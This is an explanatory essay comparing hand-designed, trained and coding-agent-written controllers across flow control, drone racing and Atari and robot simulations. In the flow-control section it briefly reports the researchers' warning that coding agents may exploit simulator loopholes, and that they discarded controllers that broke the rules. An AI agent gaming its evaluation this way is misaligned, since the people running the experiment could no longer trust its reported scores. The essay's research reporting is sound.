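In *Heuristic Learning for Active Flow Control Using Coding Agents* (July 2026), Garnier, Viquerat and Hachem had language models write the control laws as programs. The paper uses thirteen benchmarks, six from Becktepe and colleagues and seven simpler ones from a suite called BEACON. The thirteen include cylinders, turbulent channels, a liquid film running down a wall, a sloshing tank and two fluids that the controller has to mix.

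A coding agent first inspected the measurements, actions and reward. It then wrote a controller, ran it in the simulator, studied the results and revised the program, keeping a log of everything it tried. Near the end it removed parts that didn't help and tested the simplified controller under new conditions. The agent could not use neural networks, change the simulator or read its hidden state. It had the same total number of environment steps as reinforcement learning, including steps from trials it stopped early.

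The best written law for each benchmark beat the best of three reinforcement learning methods on eight benchmarks, tied on two and lost on three. In the turbulent channel, it reduced drag by nearly 40%, compared with about 30% for the best trained network. On one of the benchmarks where it lost, an easy version of the cylinder with jets, Garnier and colleagues also ran the controllers for 400 steps instead of the usual 80. The PPO network became unstable soon after step 80, while the written law and a network trained with another method, SAC, stayed stable.

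The channel law is short enough to explain in full. At each point it takes the velocity away from the wall, v, and the velocity along it, u. It subtracts the wall-wide average from each and divides by the standard deviation. The push is then:

s = −0.264 v + 0.211 u

Finally, the program averages each value with its neighbours, subtracts the mean so that no fluid enters overall, and limits the result to between −0.3 and 0.3.

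The term in v is opposition control with rescaled measurements. The term in u adds blowing where the fluid moves quickly along the wall and suction where it moves slowly. When fast fluid comes down or slow fluid rises, as is typical of turbulence near a wall, both terms act in the same direction. Without the u term, the score fell to between 0.10 and 0.16, a drag reduction of 10% to 16%. This suggests the trained networks may have beaten opposition control mainly because they also received u as an input. A weighted sum of the two measurements, with some rescaling and smoothing, beat the networks.

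Dividing by the standard deviation also keeps the jets from easing off as the turbulence weakens, as they would under ordinary opposition control. The benchmark doesn't penalize the energy this takes. Garnier and colleagues found that the law nearly stopped working without the rescaling, but removing it also changes how hard the jets push, so it's difficult to tell which change was responsible.

### Were the comparisons equal?

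The trained networks on the six larger benchmarks could probably have been better. Becktepe and colleagues ran them with default settings, which they acknowledge may not give each method's best performance. The coding agents, by contrast, tuned their laws to each task, and some of the constants have eight or more digits.

The controllers didn't always have the same inputs either. For a harder version of the cylinder, the written law uses the lift force whenever the simulator reports it, while the standard networks receive only velocities from the sensors. In one heat-convection task, the published law controls 15 heaters, although the benchmark is listed with 10. If that law produced the reported score, it had more heaters than the networks it was compared with.

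Like the evolved Centipede player, two of the twelve laws that Garnier and colleagues print don't use their measurements, so they aren't feedback laws. The mixing program shears the fluid one way for 42 steps, another way for the next 42, and the first way again for the last 16. The other program controls an oscillator in a stream on a fixed timetable. Such programs can earn high scores when every trial unfolds in much the same way, but they can't respond to a disturbance.

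The choice of language model mattered a great deal. On the seven BEACON tasks, the average normalised score was 1.13 for GPT-5.5 running in OpenAI's Codex, 0.98 for Claude Fable 5, 0.88 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 0.50 for Gemini 3 Pro. All four had the same instructions and simulator budget. (OpenAI supported the experiments.)

### New conditions and fewer sensors

Garnier and colleagues also tried three laws on harder versions of their tasks. In a faster flow, the cylinder law scored −0.62 unchanged and 0.24 after more search. A convection law scored 0.50 unchanged and 0.69 after adaptation. The printed laws for the easy and hard convection tasks differ in a single number, which makes the heaters change more gradually in the harder task.

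The original liquid-film law, for five jets, takes a stretch of film upstream of each jet and calculates the average flow, the slope, the curvature and the value at the end nearest the jet. It combines these into one number, and 11 steps later the jet pushes the other way. Garnier and colleagues explain the delay as the time a wave takes to arrive. To adapt the law to ten jets, the agent shortened the delay to 8 steps, weakened the push and adjusted two other constants. An engineer can see exactly what changed, which is much harder with the weights of a retrained network. But the adapted law still took about 500 episodes, or 200,000 steps, to beat the best trained network.

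For the sensor test, the team reduced the number of measurements in a convection task from 192 to 144, 96, 48 and finally 12, which come from a single sensor. The written laws did almost as well with 48 measurements as with 192 and got clearly worse only with 12. The performance of a network trained with TD3, a later version of DDPG, declined steadily and then dropped sharply at 12. The agents searched for a new law for each set of sensors, so the test doesn't show that a finished law would keep working if it lost a sensor.

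Extra measurements didn't help the agents. When they could use data from the whole flow around the cylinder, their best law scored −0.33, compared with −0.12 for the law that used the ordinary sensors. Having more inputs to choose from may have made the search harder.

### The effort behind each route

| Controller | Design effort | Search effort | Computing power | Inherited knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
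| Opposition control | Form of the law, height of the sensors; hours not reported | None beyond comparing sensor heights | Very little to run; cost of the test simulations not reported | Research on turbulence near walls |
| DDPG in the channel | Inputs, reward, network, episode length; hours not reported | 1.2 million environment steps per training run | Not reported | Flow simulator, learning library |
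| Genetic programming on the cylinder | Operations, sensor positions, reward; hours not reported | More than 300 trials per session to take the lead | Not reported | Flow simulator, evolution library |
| Coding agents on thirteen benchmarks | Instructions, rules, checks for cheating; hours not reported | Same number of steps as reinforcement learning | $11.90 per task in fees for Codex; simulator cost not reported | Flow simulators, pretrained language model |

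The $11.90 fee covers only the language model. On the larger benchmarks, the simulations probably cost much more, since Becktepe and colleagues used over 25,000 hours of graphics-processor time for their own experiments. Equal numbers of environment steps also don't mean equal effort, because the coding agent uses computing power to read results and write code between trials.

The account also omits human supervision. Garnier and colleagues discarded any controller that broke the rules and warn that, without such checks, an agent may exploit loopholes in the simulator. They don't say how many controllers they discarded or how long the checking took. Two of the thirteen benchmarks are harder versions of others, and the protocol allows a search to start from a law found earlier. If a search on a harder version starts this way, its budget doesn't include the steps spent on the easier one.

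The largest uncounted item is the knowledge already in the language model. Garnier and colleagues write that the mechanisms in the liquid-film law emerged without the user prescribing them. But the model's pretraining data very probably covered opposition control and delayed feedback, and the channel law contains a version of opposition control. The experiment can't show how much came from the agent's trials and how much from pretraining. A flow for which nobody had published a control law would be a better test.

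## Drone racing: planned trajectories against a trained network

The flow-control experiments all ran in simulators, but in drone racing, researchers have compared designed and trained controllers on a physical machine, close to the limit of its motors. A racing drone has four propellers and must fly through a series of square gates in a fixed order as fast as possible. Human pilots steer by remote control, wearing goggles that show the view from the drone's camera. At racing speed a small error can cause a crash, so weaknesses in a controller show up quickly.

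*Reaching the Limit in Autonomous Racing* (Song, Romero and colleagues, 2023) compared two designed controllers with a trained network on the same drone and track.

### Planning a path and following it

The designed pipeline consists of a model of the drone, a path computed in advance and a controller that follows the path. The model is a set of equations for how the drone, treated as a rigid body, moves in response to its propellers. An optimisation program uses these equations to find the fastest flight through the track. The program takes hours, so it has to run before the race. The resulting path specifies where the drone should be at every moment.

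During the flight, model predictive control keeps the drone close to the timetable. At each step, it minimises:

J = Σ (‖xₖ − x_ref,k‖_Q + ‖uₖ − u_ref,k‖_R)

Here xₖ is the drone's predicted state k steps ahead, uₖ is the command at that step, and "ref" marks the planned values. Q and R set the size of the penalties, as they do in LQR. Song and colleagues call this method trajectory tracking.

Contouring control, the other designed method, follows a planned path without a fixed schedule. It penalises distance from the path and fast rotation, and rewards progress along the path. One constant sets the weight given to speed relative to accuracy. The path comes from a simpler model that treats the drone as a point, so it takes much less time to compute.

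### Rewarding progress through the gates

The trained network has no path to follow. Its 36 inputs describe the drone's velocity and orientation and the corners of the next two gates, and its outputs are the total thrust and three rotation rates. Song and colleagues trained it in a simulator with a version of PPO. At each step the reward was:

r = dₖ₋₁ − dₖ − 0.01‖ω‖

Here dₖ is the distance to the centre of the next gate after step k, and ω is the drone's rotation rate. The drone lost 10 points for crashing and gained 10 for finishing the race. An earlier network from the same laboratory had flown a physical drone at up to 60 km/h (Song, Steinweg and colleagues, 2021, *Autonomous Drone Racing with Deep Reinforcement Learning*).

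Lap time would be the obvious score, but it is known only at the end of a lap, and a network that can't finish a lap would learn nothing from it. Progress provides feedback at every step. However, the progress made on the way to a gate adds up to the same total however long the drone takes:

(d₀ − d₁) + (d₁ − d₂) + … + (dₙ₋₁ − dₙ) = d₀ − dₙ

Flying faster increases the total reward because later rewards count for less in training. If each step of delay multiplied a reward by 0.99, for example, a metre of progress made 50 steps later would count for only about 60% as much. Like the tracking cost, the progress reward is therefore a substitute for lap time.

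### Lap times and crashes

Song and colleagues used the simple rigid-body model to produce all three controllers. They then tested each one in simulation from 50 random starting positions, with a delay of 40 milliseconds. In tests on the simple model, they also varied thrust and drag at random. The other tests used a more realistic simulator, which calculated the forces on the propeller blades in detail. The table shows average lap times and the share of successful attempts.

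| Tested on | Trajectory tracking | Contouring control | Trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple model | 4.92 s, 44% | 5.03 s, 76% | 5.14 s, 100% |
| Realistic simulator | No successful lap | 5.34 s, 20% | 5.26 s, 100% |
| Physical drone | No successful lap | 5.54 s, 50% | 5.35 s, 85% |

Trajectory tracking was the fastest method on the model it was designed for, but on the physical drone it crashed right after take-off. The network needed no adjustment on the physical drone.

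The designed methods are more reliable when their users accept slower laps. Earlier researchers had planned a trajectory that used less thrust than the drone could deliver, and the drone tracked it successfully every time, with a lap time of 6.12 seconds. After an expert tuned contouring control for reliability at the track, it averaged 5.8 seconds. These times are 14% and 8% slower than the network's, but the network failed in 15% of its real-world attempts.

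### A better objective or a better optimiser?

The network might have won because reinforcement learning optimises better, or because it had a better objective. To separate these explanations, Song and colleagues trained another network to follow the planned trajectory, using the same cost function as model predictive control. It followed the trajectory less closely than model predictive control did. They also compared trajectory following with the progress reward, using the same training algorithm for both. Neither network was trained with domain randomisation, so randomisation couldn't explain the difference between them.

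| Objective | Model predictive control | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the planned trajectory | Optimal lap on the simple model, failure in the realistic simulator | Optimal lap on the simple model, failure in the realistic simulator |
| Make progress through the gates | Not tested | All gates passed in both |

Song and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning won because it optimised a better objective. In their view, dividing the task into planning and tracking limits what the controller can do.

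The fastest possible trajectory uses all the available power all the time, which leaves no spare thrust for correcting errors. A real drone soon departs from the plan because its battery voltage drops and the air doesn't behave exactly as modeled. The controller then steers the drone back toward its planned position for that moment, but the controller's cost function contains no information about the gates.

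A drone flying at 20 metres per second that is a tenth of a second late is 2 metres behind its planned position. If the planned path has already turned a corner beyond the gate, flying straight towards that position may take the drone into the gate's frame. A controller rewarded for progress does not have to keep to a schedule, so it can take a different line through the gate and continue from there. In the simulations, the network trained this way left more room at the gates than the one trained to follow the trajectory.

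### Giving the designed controller another objective

A designer can also change the objective. Contouring control does this by removing the timetable, and it completed half of its attempts on the physical drone, while trajectory tracking completed none. Song and colleagues say that classic optimal control can't use the progress reward as its objective, because it typically needs objectives that are continuous, smooth and often convex. A convex objective has no separate local minima where a search can get stuck.

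This answer is not decisive. Song and colleagues' model predictive controller was already solving a nonconvex problem, because the drone's equations of motion are nonlinear. The distance to a gate is continuous, and the jumps in the progress objective come from the switch to the next gate and the penalty for crashing, which a designer might be able to smooth out. The experiment shows that the objective matters a great deal to a trained network, but it didn't test model predictive control with a similar objective, so it leaves open how well that would work.

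The optimisation method still matters in two ways. Reinforcement learning can optimise a non-smooth objective directly. It also optimises before the flight and can account for distant consequences, whereas model predictive control has to compute an answer in a fraction of a second and plans only a short way ahead.

### Swift against human champions

In June 2022, a network trained by Song and colleagues in ten minutes on an ordinary workstation set faster laps than three professional pilots, but it relied on 36 external cameras that measured the drone's position almost perfectly. Swift, a system from the same laboratory in Zurich, raced the same three pilots using only the sensors on the drone. *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) reports that Swift won 5 of 9 races against Alex Vanover, 4 of 7 against Thomas Bitmatta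 and 6 of 9 against Marvin Schaepper. Vanover and Bitmatta had won international titles, and Schaepper was a three-time Swiss champion.

Each race was three laps of a track with seven gates. Swift set the fastest race time, half a second ahead of the best human time. Of its ten losses, four came from hitting the opponent, four from hitting a gate, and two from being slower. Swift had a delay of 40 milliseconds between sensing and acting, compared with about 220 for expert pilots, but its camera took 30 images per second while theirs took 120.

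Swift's first round of training took 50 minutes and 100 million environment steps. Kaufmann and colleagues then flew the network on the real track for about 50 seconds while external cameras recorded the drone's true position. They measured the errors in the onboard position estimates and the simulated accelerations, added them to the simulator and trained the network for another 20 million steps.

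These corrections were essential. In simulated tests with realistic aerodynamics or sensor errors, a planned trajectory and two trained networks, one of them with domain randomisation, failed to complete a single lap without the flight data. This is hard to reconcile with the experiment by Song and colleagues, in which a network rewarded for progress coped with realistic aerodynamics without randomisation. Differences in how the networks were trained may explain the disagreement. Even so, a good objective isn't always enough. When Kaufmann and colleagues gave all the methods the same data on sensor errors, the alternatives improved, but only Swift completed the track reliably.

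### Competitions in 2025 and 2026

Swift raced in its developers' own arena, but in April 2025 autonomous drones raced in an independent competition in Abu Dhabi. The organisers gave every autonomous team the same type of drone, with a single forward-facing camera and motion sensors, and banned external tracking and precise measurement of the track. A team from Delft University of Technology won both the individual time trial and a knockout tournament against human pilots (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026, *MonoRace*). No autonomous drone had beaten a human pilot in an international racing competition before, according to *An AI-racing drone beat the best humans and set a world record* (DeGeurin, 2026).

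The Delft drone's fastest time for two laps through eleven gates was 16.56 seconds, and it reached just over 100 km/h. The best human time in the knockout tournament was 19.14 seconds. But the official results list no finishing time for any of the three pilots the drone beat, or for either drone in the final, so the tournament was partly a test of who could avoid crashing.

The winning Delft network had three layers of 64 neurons, or about 10,000 weights, and ran on the drone's small flight-control chip. It commanded the four motors directly, 500 times a second, whereas Swift's network set the drone's rotation rates and left the motors to a conventional PID controller. Bahnam and colleagues say direct control allows faster flight because a conventional inner controller becomes unpredictable near the motors' limits.

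The researchers trained several networks with different balances between speed and safety. The most cautious network took about 23 seconds and succeeded in 38 of 43 flights. The one that won the time trial took about 17 seconds and succeeded in five of seven flights.

A human won the next tournament in January 2026. Minchan Kim beat a drone from the team TII Racing in a best-of-nine final after the drone made a mistake (Dajani, 2026, *Human edges AI in dramatic drone racing finale in Abu Dhabi*). TII Racing had set the fastest autonomous lap (MEA Tech Watch, 2026, *A2RL Drone Championship Sets the Pace for AI in Autonomous Flight*). The Delft team won the multi-drone autonomous race. It had come third in that event a year earlier because its drone couldn't detect the others and flew into one of them.

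In the semi-final of another 2026 competition, the AI Grand Prix, teams could not plan an exact path in advance because nobody knew exactly where the gates would be, Brejlová writes in *Z tisíců týmů až mezi deset nejlepších*. About 3,000 teams had entered, and 15 reached the semi-final, all with identical drones. A team from Kazakhstan flew at full speed into the frame of the first gate. A Czech team's drone looked for one gate at a time and flew through it carefully, which was slow but earned ninth place and a spot in the final. Swift and the Delft drone both relied on a map of the gates, so they too would have lost some of their prior knowledge in this task.

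### The design work behind the trained networks

| | Song and colleagues | Swift | MonoRace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the drone's position | External cameras | Onboard cameras, motion sensors, map of the gates | One onboard camera, motion sensors, map of the gates |
| Preparation for the reality gap | Measured delay, random drag and thrust | Errors measured in 50 seconds of flight | Random variation of nearly all model parameters, mostly by 40% to 50% |
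| Control of the motors | Conventional inner controller | Conventional inner controller | Network |
| Training time | 10 minutes | 50 minutes, plus fine-tuning | Not reported |

Training the network still required a model of the drone. The Delft team fitted its simulator to recordings of fast flights and added terms for effects that matter only at high speed. The team also took off the propellers and threw the drone spinning through the air to measure how its uneven weight affected its rotation.

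The reward also took work to design and revise. Bahnam and colleagues list eight terms, including a bonus for passing a gate and penalties for crossing it off-centre or turning the camera away from it. One early network switched the motors back and forth between minimum and maximum power until they overheated, so the team added a penalty for abrupt changes.

Most of the engineering in MonoRace went into working out where the drone was. A separate network marks the gates in each image, a hand-written program finds their corners, and a filter combines the resulting position with readings from the motion sensors. In hard turns, the acceleration exceeded the accelerometer's range, and the false readings caused the winning time-trial network to crash in two of four flights. The team then had the software use accelerations predicted by the drone model whenever the sensor readings looked wrong,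 and the next three flights succeeded. The camera's flexible mount also shifted after crashes and repairs. To recalibrate the camera, the team flew a lap with a cautious network and adjusted the assumed camera angles until the predicted gates matched the images.

The trained system therefore still separates vision from control, a division similar to the one between planning and tracking. The control network learned to fly as if its position estimate were always perfect, and it can't detect when the estimate is poor. Bahnam and colleagues call this a weakness and suggest training vision and control together. They had to add the penalty for looking away from the gates partly because of this division.

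Some of the work was years old. The idea behind the Delft controller came from research on landing spacecraft, and the European Space Agency (ESA, 2025) traces it to one of its own laboratories. Autonomous racing drones reached only 0.6 metres per second at a 2016 competition, compared with 28 in Abu Dhabi. Song and colleagues trained a network in ten minutes, but this followed years of work on simulators, drones and training methods, so the training time is a very poor measure of how hard it was to make a drone fly this fast.

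## Controllers written by a coding agent

The networks that won drone races needed years of engineering around them. Coding agents can now do some of that engineering, and in the flow-control study they wrote the control laws too. Two months earlier, Jiayi Weng's *Learning Beyond Gradients* (2026) reported similar experiments with video games and simulated robots. Weng maintains EnvPool, a library of game simulators, and wanted to test whether the games behaved correctly without running a neural network for every test, which took too much computation. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, running GPT-5.4, wrote the controllers as ordinary Python programs without training a network.

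Weng first asked the agent for a strategy that solves the game Breakout and got a mediocre program. A low score doesn't show whether a program misreads the screen, presses the wrong buttons or plays badly, so Weng then asked the agent to maintain a complete test routine. The agent had to check what each action does, write code to locate the objects, play full games, log every trial, study videos of the failures, and then revise and simplify the program without lowering its score.

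### Four versions of a Breakout program

In Breakout, the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. There are two walls, each worth 432 points, so the maximum score is 864.

The agent found the ball, paddle and bricks by their colours. It then compared their positions with the console's 128 bytes of memory to find out which bytes stored them, and from then on the program read the memory instead of the picture. To decide where to put the paddle, it calculates where the ball will come down:

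x_landing = x + vₓ (y_paddle − y) / v_y

Here x and y are the ball's position, and vₓ and v_y are its speeds across and down the screen. If the ball is 60 pixels above the paddle and each step moves it 3 pixels down and 2 pixels to the right, it will reach the paddle's height 20 steps later, 40 pixels further right. The program also accounts for bounces off the side walls.

The first version scored 99, and a later one scored 387 after a total of 43,303 environment steps. That version returned the ball reliably, but the ball had settled into a repeating path that hit no more bricks. Weng remarks that a human programmer might have kept improving the accuracy of the returns. The agent found the loop by studying the video and the last few dozen steps of the log. It added a rule that, after 1,024 steps without scoring, the program aims 12 pixels to one side of the landing point, then 12 pixels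 to the other side, then 6 pixels each way. This raised the score to 507.

The next fault was that the paddle overshot fast balls that were already low, because the program aimed six steps ahead of them. Aiming three steps ahead raised the score to 839.

The last fault came from the rule that breaks loops, whose offset pulled the paddle away from the ball when only a few bricks were left. The agent changed the rule so that, after the first wall, the offset shrinks during the ball's last eight steps. For example, a 12-pixel offset shrinks to 6 pixels by the time the ball is four steps away. The agent also corrected the paddle's position by 2 pixels to allow for a one-step delay between command and movement. The program then scored 864 in all three test games.

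The evolved programs of Wilson and colleagues averaged 13.2 on Breakout. They had only 40 operations and the picture to work with, and their low score clearly doesn't show the limit of what programs can do.

### A walking robot that plans ahead

The Ant is a simulated robot with four legs and eight joints, and its reward depends mainly on how fast it moves forward. Weng ruled out neural networks but didn't suggest a method. The agent began with a rhythmic gait, in which each joint's target angle rises and falls in a wave and proportional-derivative control pushes the joint towards that target. The left and right legs are half a cycle apart.

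Tuning raised the return from about 2,290 to 3,160, but a broad search over the settings did not reliably improve it. The agent then added a form of model predictive control. At every step, the program tests dozens of short sequences of small random changes to the gait in a simulated copy of the robot and follows the best one.

| Version of the Ant controller | Return | Environment steps so far |
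|---|---|---|
| Rhythmic gait | 2,292 | 5,000 |
| Correction for turning, new settings | 2,858 | 20,000 |
| More complex leg rhythm | 3,162 | 50,000 |
| Planning six steps ahead | 3,636 | 62,000 |
| Planning eight steps ahead, new settings | 4,647 | 73,000 |
| Each plan starts from the previous one | 5,165 | 85,000 |
| Faster gait, larger corrections | 5,759 | 95,000 |
| Gait adapts to speed | 6,146 | 106,300 |

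The last figure comes from a single trial. Over five trials, the final controller averaged 6,006, which Weng places in the usual range for deep reinforcement learning. A similar controller for the half-cheetah averaged 11,837, slightly more than SAC, a gradient-trained method, had reached after 10 million steps.

### 342 unattended runs on 57 games

Breakout and the Ant could be lucky choices, so Weng ran the same routine on 57 Atari games without human help. Each game had three runs that used the screen image and three that used the console's memory, for 342 runs in total. The agents could not read a game's source code, and they had to count every step, including test steps. Weng compared the results with those of two standard versions of PPO, one from OpenAI and one from the CleanRL library. In the table, 0 is the score of random play and 1 is that of a human player.

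| Median over the 57 games | About 1 million steps | About 10 million steps |
|---|---|---|
| Agents, picture | 0.32 | 0.81 |
| Agents, memory | 0.26 | 0.59 |
| PPO, OpenAI | Clearly lower | 0.88 |
| PPO, CleanRL | Clearly lower | 0.92 |

The agents were well ahead after a million steps, but PPO had overtaken them by 10 million. When Weng took the better kind of input for each game at the end of the runs, the agents' median was 0.83, compared with 0.80 and 0.98 for the two versions of PPO. Taking the best of six runs for each game gives 1.18, but this favours the agents.

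The written programs were relatively strong on Asterix, James Bond, Centipede, Bowling, Skiing and Tennis. PPO was much stronger on Atlantis, Video Pinball, Up'n Down, Assault, Road Runner and Star Gunner. Both the programs and PPO did far better than humans on Breakout, Boxing, Krull, Double Dunk and Demon Attack. The low-compute searches of 2017 and 2018 did far worse than A3C on Asterix and Breakout, but the written programs' results show that those two games evidently don't require gradient training on the game itself.

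Montezuma's Revenge was the clearest failure. The player has to cross a room full of traps to fetch a key before scoring any points. In an early search, the agent got the player closer to the key but scored nothing. One unattended run later scored 400, more than any of the five deep learning methods in the comparison by Wilson and colleagues, but it used a memorised list of 86 moves, each about 20 steps long. The program essentially plays back the list without checking the screen, so it can't recover from a mistake. Weng's settings also switched off the random repetition of moves that researchers often use to make memorised sequences fail.

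Weng concludes that ordinary if-then rules are a poor fit for this game. Weng thinks a better program would need moves it can combine, ways to return to the plan after a failure, and a long-term memory.

### Costs outside the step count

Weng's comparison counts environment steps but not the computing power the agent used, as Weng acknowledges. Equal step counts may also not mean equal playing time, because the agents chose an action on every frame, while networks for Atari usually choose one on every fourth frame.

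The count also excludes the steps that the Ant controller simulates while planning. One intermediate version compared 48 sequences of eight steps each, so every real step took 384 simulated ones. At that rate, a trial of 1,000 steps takes 384,000 simulated steps, more than three times as many as Weng logged for the entire search. The controller also plans with the same physics engine that runs the test, so its predictions are almost perfect. The usual reinforcement learning methods produce a network that acts without a simulator, so a fairer comparison with them would use the gait without planning, which reached about 3,160. A score that relies on almost perfect predictions is also weak evidence of how a controller performs when the physics changes, which *ControlHarbor* (2026) tests on several simulated walkers.

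For Breakout, the agent also wrote a version that uses only the picture. It scored 310, then 428, and reached 864 after seven games and 14,504 steps. But the agent had already worked out the landing rule, the loop-breaking rule and the late-game correction with the version that read the console's memory, so it mainly had to replace the part that locates the objects. Weng warns against describing this as learning Breakout from pictures in 14,504 steps.

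After the simple request failed, Weng also supplied part of the solution by specifying what the test routine had to include. Such choices can matter a lot. In an earlier project, *Learning Game-Playing Agents with Generative Code Optimization*, Kuang, Rong and colleagues (2025) had a language model revise programs for three Atari games. On Pong, where 21 is a perfect score, the best program scored only 7 when the model received feedback from short excerpts of play. The best program scored 21 when the model also received results from full games and advice the researchers had written for different levels of performance. *Understanding the Challenges in Iterative Generative Optimization with LLMs* (Nie, Daull and colleagues, 2026) tested how much play a model should see before each revision. Longer excerpts worked better on four of eight Atari games, and a single step did on the other four.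 Somebody has to make this choice for every task, and a count of environment steps doesn't include that work.

### Weng's thesis about maintenance

Weng argues that many hand-written rules failed because they were too hard for people to maintain, not because they were too weak. A programmer adds a rule to fix one case and breaks another, then adds a second rule, and eventually nobody dares to delete anything. A coding agent can rerun every old test after each change and replace accumulated patches with simpler code. The tests then preserve old abilities, whereas a network can lose them when further training changes its weights.

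The experiments support only part of this thesis. They show that an agent can write good rules quickly, but each search dealt with a game or robot that never changed, so they provide little evidence about maintaining a program for years. Weng also didn't measure how long a human programmer would have needed. *Embodied First Exam* (2026) reports a comparison with people. Teams programmed a four-legged robot, and Claude Opus 4.7 later did the tasks they had completed, working alone, in about a twentieth of the fastest team's time.

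Other studies suggest that maintenance remains difficult for language models. In *Code to Control* (Ahmed, Tenenbaum and colleagues, 2026), a small model revised Atari programs after every game. In 72% of 360 games, the current program scored below the best one found so far in its run. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 121 searches on mathematics and programming tasks. About 30% of the lines the models added were exact copies of lines they had deleted earlier. Weng's tests and replays should catch some of these errors, but Weng gives no comparable failure rates.

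Montezuma's Revenge also counts against the simplest form of the thesis, since the limit there seems to be what the program could express. Weng accepts that such limits exist, particularly for complex perception and for generalising over long tasks. Weng can't imagine an agent solving ImageNet, a test of recognising objects in photographs, with Python code and no neural network. A few colour rules can find the objects in Atari games because their colours and shapes are fixed, whereas the same object can look very different from one photograph to the next.

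Written programs can handle more than Atari graphics, though. In *Think Offline, Act in Real Time* (Qiu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), the controllers saw only the screen while the games kept running. Programs written by a language model averaged 47.8% progress over 170 tasks, compared with 30.9% for a trained network with 2 billion weights. The images were still computer game graphics rather than photographs. For robots, Weng suggests using small networks for perception and written code for rules, safety limits and recovery from errors. The Delft racing drone divided the work similarly, but it also used a network for control.

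### Code from a model, numbers from a search

Language models also have trouble with fine motor control. In *When are LLMs Sufficient Policy Optimizers for Sequential RL Tasks?*, Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill (2026) had Gemini 3 Pro write and revise controllers for 19 tasks. The programs matched or beat the best reinforcement learning method on 15 of them, often with far fewer environment steps. They did worse on the MuJoCo tasks, where a controller has to set the torque of each joint, but did well on other robot tasks, where it only has to specify how far the robot's hand should move.

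For the MuJoCo tasks, Ahmed and colleagues divided the work. The language model writes a list of formulas, φ, that calculate useful quantities from the measurements o and the time t. A search then finds the table of weights, W, that turns them into torques:

a = clip(W φ(o, t))

Clipping keeps each torque within the allowed range. The search is the simple random search of Mania and colleagues, which had previously been applied directly to the measurements. For the half-cheetah, the formulas described the body's posture, leg positions, forward speed and a regular rhythm. The search gave most of the weight to the formulas that depend on the body's current state. With the finished controller, the half-cheetah travelled 213 metres in 1,000 steps and earned a return of 3,959.

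Ahmed and colleagues compared their controllers mainly with planners that used a simulator written by a language model, and their controllers won on nine of ten bodies. They also beat a planner with the true simulator on six bodies. That planner scored only 1,305 on the Ant, so an exact copy of the simulator isn't enough by itself to score well. Weng's controller therefore probably owed much of its success to its underlying gait.

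The main comparison leaves out a simple alternative, the same random search without the model's formulas. Mania and colleagues had reached 5,024 on the half-cheetah and 11,600 on the humanoid that way. With the formulas, the humanoid earned only 473 and ended slightly behind its starting point, because most of its reward came from not falling. The results don't show that the formulas helped, but because the search budgets differed, they don't prove that the formulas were harmful either.

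For Atari, the model wrote the whole program, including its numerical values. On Pong, one version steered the paddle towards the ball's current position and lost by 8 points. After analysing that game, the model wrote a version that aimed five steps ahead of the ball and won by 18. The best programs beat PPO trained for 20 million steps on three of six games, although they received a ready-made list of objects instead of the picture. Ahmed and colleagues report that all six games together took 120 model calls and 487,000 tokens.

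Separating a program's code from its constants makes it easier to tell which must change when the task does. Ahmed and colleagues changed the physics of the game Flappy Bird, then adjusted only the constants in their programs. This fully restored play in three of the five cases where the original program had failed. With gravity reversed, no choice of constants worked, because the program needed different rules.

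Pelleriti and colleagues found a similar division in their searches. Adjusting numbers was the most common kind of edit. They also took programs from the middle of a search and tuned only the constants, using 24 evaluations per program. This matched or beat the best result of the entire search on 13 of 15 programs, so a language model is an inefficient way to choose numbers on such tasks.

### Language models as a source of mutations

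Koza's genetic programming changed programs blindly, whereas a language model can propose changes that are more likely to make sense. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, by Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, describes an early example, Google DeepMind's FunSearch. People write a scoring function and the outline of a program, and the search changes only the most important part. The system picks two earlier programs, favouring those with high scores, and shows them to the model in order of score. The model writes the next version, and the system runs it and saves it with its score. Several populations of programs evolve separately, and from time to time the system replaces the worst half of the populations with copies of programs from the better half.

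The FunSearch experiments used about a million samples from the model. One task was to find rules for packing items into bins as they arrive. Such a rule is a simple controller, since it chooses a bin based on the item and the free space. The rules that FunSearch found beat widely used ones. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) extends the same approach to larger programs. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes AlphaEvolve's two main parts in evolutionary terms, calling the model's changes mutations and the user's scoring program a fitness function.

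In *Code Evolution for Control*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) applied three such methods to a simulated lunar lander, using GPT-4o. FunSearch's method earned an average reward of 9 with about 45 calls to the model. EvoEngineer, which also gave the model statistics about each landing, descriptions of the failures and hints about the task, earned 67 with the same number of calls. With 200 calls and about a million environment steps, EvoEngineer produced a 59-line program that landed successfully 70% of the time. After the same number of steps, PPO succeeded 60% of the time but earned a higher average reward, 214 compared with 144. Guo and colleagues point out that the steps cost almost nothing in a simulator and that the main expense is the model.

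A language model can also get stuck when a task has no intermediate successes, as evolution did with Wankelmut. *COvolve* (2026) reports that a model consistently failed when it wrote controllers directly for the hardest environments, and that it needed to work through a series of easier ones first. PPO also scored close to zero on the harder environments.

### Knowledge from pretraining

As in the flow-control study, the largest uncounted effort in these experiments is the language model's pretraining. The Ant controller combines a rhythmic gait, proportional-derivative control and model predictive control, all textbook methods. Weng didn't have to name them because the model had almost certainly learned about them from text.

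It is harder to tell whether a model's solution is new or comes from its training data. Romera-Paredes and colleagues argue that a result better than any known one can't have come from the training data. For example, FunSearch found a set of 512 vectors for a well-known problem in combinatorics, larger than any previously known set of its kind. This argument works for new records, but a Breakout controller could have come from the training data, because many people have published programs for this old game.

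Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill found evidence of both memory and skill. The model reproduced the layout of one maze from public documentation, so they replaced that maze with one of their own. They also tested the model on randomly generated grid worlds that it couldn't have seen, and its programs did as well as the best reinforcement learning method. These programs used standard, general-purpose planning algorithms, such as Dijkstra's method for finding the shortest path.

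*Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a cooking game in which two players who have never met have to work together. GPT-6 Astra couldn't name any of the game's six kitchens, but its programs cooperated better than every earlier method for this problem. Failing to name a kitchen is only weak evidence that the model hadn't seen it, since people can recognise places whose names they have forgotten. Still, the result fits the grid-world experiment.

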